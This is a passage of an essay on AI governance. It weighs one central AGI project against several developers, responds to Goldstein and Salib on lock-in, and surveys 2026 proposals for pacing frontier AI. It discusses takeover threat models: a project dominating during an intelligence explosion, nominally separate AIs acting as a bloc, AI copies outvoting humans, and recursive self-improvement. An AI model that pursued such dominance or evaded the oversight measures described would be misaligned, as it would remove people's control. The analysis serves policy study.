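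Markets have a related weakness in handling externalities, the harms a business does to people who have no part in its deals. Goldstein and Salib argue that externalities need not grow with the population, since most are local, like the danger a driver poses to people on the same road. Extinction, however, would harm everyone. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a launch with a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people. It can lose no more than it owns, so even if someone survived to sue, the threat of damages would cost it only $10 billion in expectation, or $125 for each of the 80 million expected deaths. Goldstein and Salib want democratic governments to correct market failures, so they could accept this example as an argument for strict regulation. The example still weighs against letting developers compete without such regulation.

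### Whether liberal institutions would prevent lock-in

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve one set of values indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib reply that this argument requires a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power, and that no such institution has ever existed. Elections, the separation of powers and individual rights exist to stop one from forming. Goldstein and Salib also see little reason for the members of a free society to agree to permanent rule by a single body, when contracts and legislation let them make commitments that are easier to revise.

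Like Hanson's reply to MacAskill, this is a good answer to the idea that immortal software leads directly to permanent values. It is less convincing about how somebody might gain power. If one project pulls so far ahead during an intelligence explosion that nobody can restrain it, it could become dominant without anyone's agreement. Goldstein and Salib say they see no obvious path from AGI in a liberal democracy to a dominant institution, but this is a fairly obvious candidate. Elections might come too late to prevent it, since they are usually years apart and the decisive part of an explosion might last months.

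Forethought's note is more specific about how to stop one project from pulling ahead. Outsiders could oversee how the leader trains and uses its AI. The law could require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also require the leader to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one, which would limit how far those rivals could fall behind. Forethought thinks measures like these could make domination very unlikely if governments implemented them well. But every sale of weights would give thieves another place to steal them from. A government that feared engineered pandemics more than dictatorship might reasonably refuse to require such sales.

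Liberal institutions guard mainly against a takeover. They do much less to prevent slow selection among law-abiding groups, as when those that reinvest their resources outgrow those that spend them on music.

In the passages that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill says that society may have to make some institutions permanent to avoid locking in its values. He suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. Hanson's objection to strong authorities applies here too, since whoever enforced such rules could become the dominant power.

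How serious that danger is depends on what the enforcer can do. A body authorized only to cap each owner's share of the world's AI chips at one fifth has much less power over people's values than one that decides which cultures may grow. But even the narrower body would need the power to overrule the largest chip owner, and it might use that power for other purposes. Hanson adds that a power ruling Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so its values would not last forever, though that is too distant to be much comfort to anyone who dislikes them.

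### The example of the 20% plan

Goldstein and Salib compare two plans. In the illiberal one, a small group with good morals seizes power, ends democracy and steers society indefinitely. It has a 20% chance of succeeding, and success would bring 50% of the greatest possible value. The liberal plan keeps markets and democracy and is certain to bring 45%. If the illiberal plan achieves nothing when it fails, its expected value is

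0.2 × 50% = 10%,

which is far below 45%.

Goldstein and Salib use a hypothetical example to object to MacAskill's idea of "viatopia", an intermediate state of society from which a wonderful future is likely. MacAskill defines it as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best outcome. In the example, a liberal plan is worth 45% of the best outcome, and an illiberal plan is worth less than a quarter as much. Only the illiberal plan has any chance of reaching 50%, so somebody who cared only about reaching 50% would choose it. This is a sound reason to be careful with thresholds, but it isn't evidence that a liberal future would be worth 45%, and Goldstein and Salib don't claim that it is. They accept that liberalism might achieve only 10%, and say it would still be best if nothing else did better.

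Which plan comes out ahead depends on the probabilities assumed. With the paper's figures, the illiberal plan would need a 90% chance of success to match the liberal one. The liberal plan also stays ahead if liberal institutions are fairly unlikely to survive the arrival of AGI. If they survive with probability *s*, and nothing of value remains when they don't, the plan is worth 45% × *s*, which exceeds the illiberal plan's 10% as long as *s* is above about 22%. But the ranking reverses if the group that wants to seize power has a 60% chance of success and liberal institutions have a 50% chance of surviving. The illiberal plan is then worth 30% and the liberal one 22.5%.

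So *s* matters a great deal, and the example sets it to 1. Goldstein and Salib mostly discuss how well markets and democracy would work in the far future. They say less about whether these institutions would survive intact until then, though they discuss one threat in detail. If every AI had a vote, a rich person could win an election by running enough copies of an AI that shared her opinions. In a country with 150 million human voters, 150 million copies could cast as many votes as all the humans. Goldstein and Salib suggest capping AIs' total share of the vote, limiting how fast AIs may reproduce, or denying the vote to AIs that only do their owners' bidding. They think many such rules would have to be part of the constitution. Constitutions are usually slow to change, but a legislature would need to pass these rules before AIs or their owners had enough influence to block them.

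The example also has little to do with a lawful central project. A treaty organization that answers to elected governments is very different from a small group that abolishes elections, and would presumably be more likely to work. The argument against coups counts against centralized development only to the extent that the project is likely to end in a coup.

### How much confidence in cooperation is enough

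A simple calculation can show how much the case for many developers depends on cooperation. Let q be the chance that decentralized development leads to a cooperative outcome, worth V_coop. Otherwise there is destructive conflict or competition, worth V_conflict. Let E_C be the expected value of centralizing. Decentralizing is better when

q × V_coop + (1 − q) × V_conflict > E_C,

which means that q must exceed

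(E_C − V_conflict)/(V_coop − V_conflict).

The following figures are illustrative, on a scale where the best possible future is worth 1. Suppose cooperation is worth 0.6 and conflict 0.1, while centralizing is worth 0.8 if it goes well and 0.05 if it goes badly. With even odds, E_C is 0.425 and q must exceed 0.65. If centralizing has only a one-in-four chance of going well, E_C falls to 0.2375 and a q above 0.275 is enough. The last column shows what happens if conflict between AI powers is less destructive and is worth 0.3:

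| Chance that centralizing goes well | E_C | q must exceed, if conflict is worth 0.1 | q must exceed, if conflict is worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.2375 | 0.275 | Any q is enough |
| 50% | 0.425 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 70% | 0.575 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

If conflict is worth 0.1, each ten-point increase in the central project's chance of going well raises q, the required probability of cooperation, by 15 points. Once that chance exceeds about 73%, the project is worth more than 0.6, and even certainty that AIs would cooperate would not justify having many developers. Someone who thinks the project would probably fail needs very little confidence in AI cooperation to prefer many developers.

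Treating q as only the chance that AIs would keep agreements with each other overestimates it, because the outcome also has to include humans. Someone who is 80% sure that AIs would follow liberal norms among themselves, and 70% sure that those norms would then protect humans, has a q of 0.56. That is high enough if the central project has a one-in-four chance of going well, but too low if it has a one-in-two chance. The chance that nominally separate AIs would act as a single bloc reduces q further.

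The two chances, q and the central project's chance of going well, are also connected, because AIs that are easy to align would be safer both with many developers and in a single project. Suppose someone starts with a q of 0.5 and gives the central project a 35% chance of going well. Decentralizing is then worth 0.35 and centralizing about 0.31. If she learns that AIs are more trustworthy than she thought, she might raise q to 0.7 and the project's chance to 60%. Decentralizing is now worth 0.45 and centralizing 0.5, so her increased trust in AIs has led her to favor centralizing. Better government could have the same effect. Forethought notes that good versions of both strategies depend heavily on the US government doing its job well.

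The formula leaves out the risks of creating a single project. If trying to create one had a 20% chance of starting a war that left nothing of value, E_C at even odds would fall from 0.425 to 0.34, and the required q would fall from 0.65 to 0.48. The formula also leaves out the value of being able to change course. Several companies can merge later if competition turns out badly, but a project that nobody can challenge may never agree to split up. This favors starting with several developers, unless they would publish weights in the meantime, which could not be undone.

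### Pacing several developers at once

Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of each strategy matters more than the choice between one project and several. It describes two arrangements that avoid some of the worst risks of both. In one, a central project trains base models and tests their safety, but has to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies that adapt and sell them. In the other, several companies build AI but need a central body's approval before training significantly more capable models.

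Many of the 2026 proposals are closer to the arrangement with several companies. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They say competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In August, the technology writer Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, pointed to a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before their wide release, and to a proposal from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a body that would test models across the industry. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on September 12.

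Amodei made the most concrete of these proposals on November 30. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier of AI:

- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government, or auditors it had approved, would test models and could block training or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.
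- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees.
- After a large jump in capability, a company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one. The regulator could extend the wait.
- Models above certain levels of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, and the regulator could block those that didn't.

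The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build their own successors without human involvement. It would slow development proportionally more as AI sped up the work, which is when slowing it would matter most. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build each generation of models. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 270 days, making it 1.5 times as long. If AI cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait would make the cycle four times as long. Even if building took almost no time, the company could complete only about four generations a year. It could still use its older models during the wait, or make each generation a bigger leap, so the rule would slow an intelligence explosion without ruling one out.

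Anthropic has begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily. According to Mynavi News, it delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, to improve the model's security and alignment. It is also testing a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. If every company waited only 14 days, the limit would be about 26 generations a year instead of four.

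OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, also combines competition with central limits. The company says that competition drives progress and helps prevent concentration of power, but that society should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This limit would require an agreed measure of capability and someone able to enforce the limit on every competitor, which would restore some of the central power that competition is supposed to prevent.

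In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Karpf (2026) objects to letting companies decide the pace themselves. He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently ahead. A general slowdown could therefore protect its position. This is a good reason for somebody else to set the terms, though it doesn't make a slowdown wrong. Competition law is another reason, because an agreement among rivals to develop products more slowly resembles a cartel's agreement to limit output. In *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) advise AI developers on how to reduce the legal risk. A law that imposed the same pace on everyone would largely avoid this problem.

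So far the federal government has relied on the voluntary White House accord, and on December 3 officials met the six companies that had signed it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. These steps could reveal whether a model is accessing systems in unexpected ways, but they don't give any official the power to stop a model's training, which is the part of Amodei's proposal closest to central control.

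People who doubt that the United States could go further usually point to China. In September the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before traveling to Shenzhen for talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aims included sharing ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and setting up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. None of these measures would slow AI development in either country, but shared tests would make it easier to write a treaty that did.

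ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down considerably without a treaty. Chinese developers save time by following American ones, for example by training on the outputs of American models and adopting methods that have already worked. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help, Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If American companies held back new models for six months of extra testing, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, and the gap might stay about the same. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

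These estimates come from one analysis and depend on how much Chinese developers gain by following. If they are roughly right, the United States could get much of the extra time expected from a merger by regulating several companies at once, with less concentration of power. The estimates support a permanent ban in one country less strongly, because China could keep advancing on its own, though more slowly.
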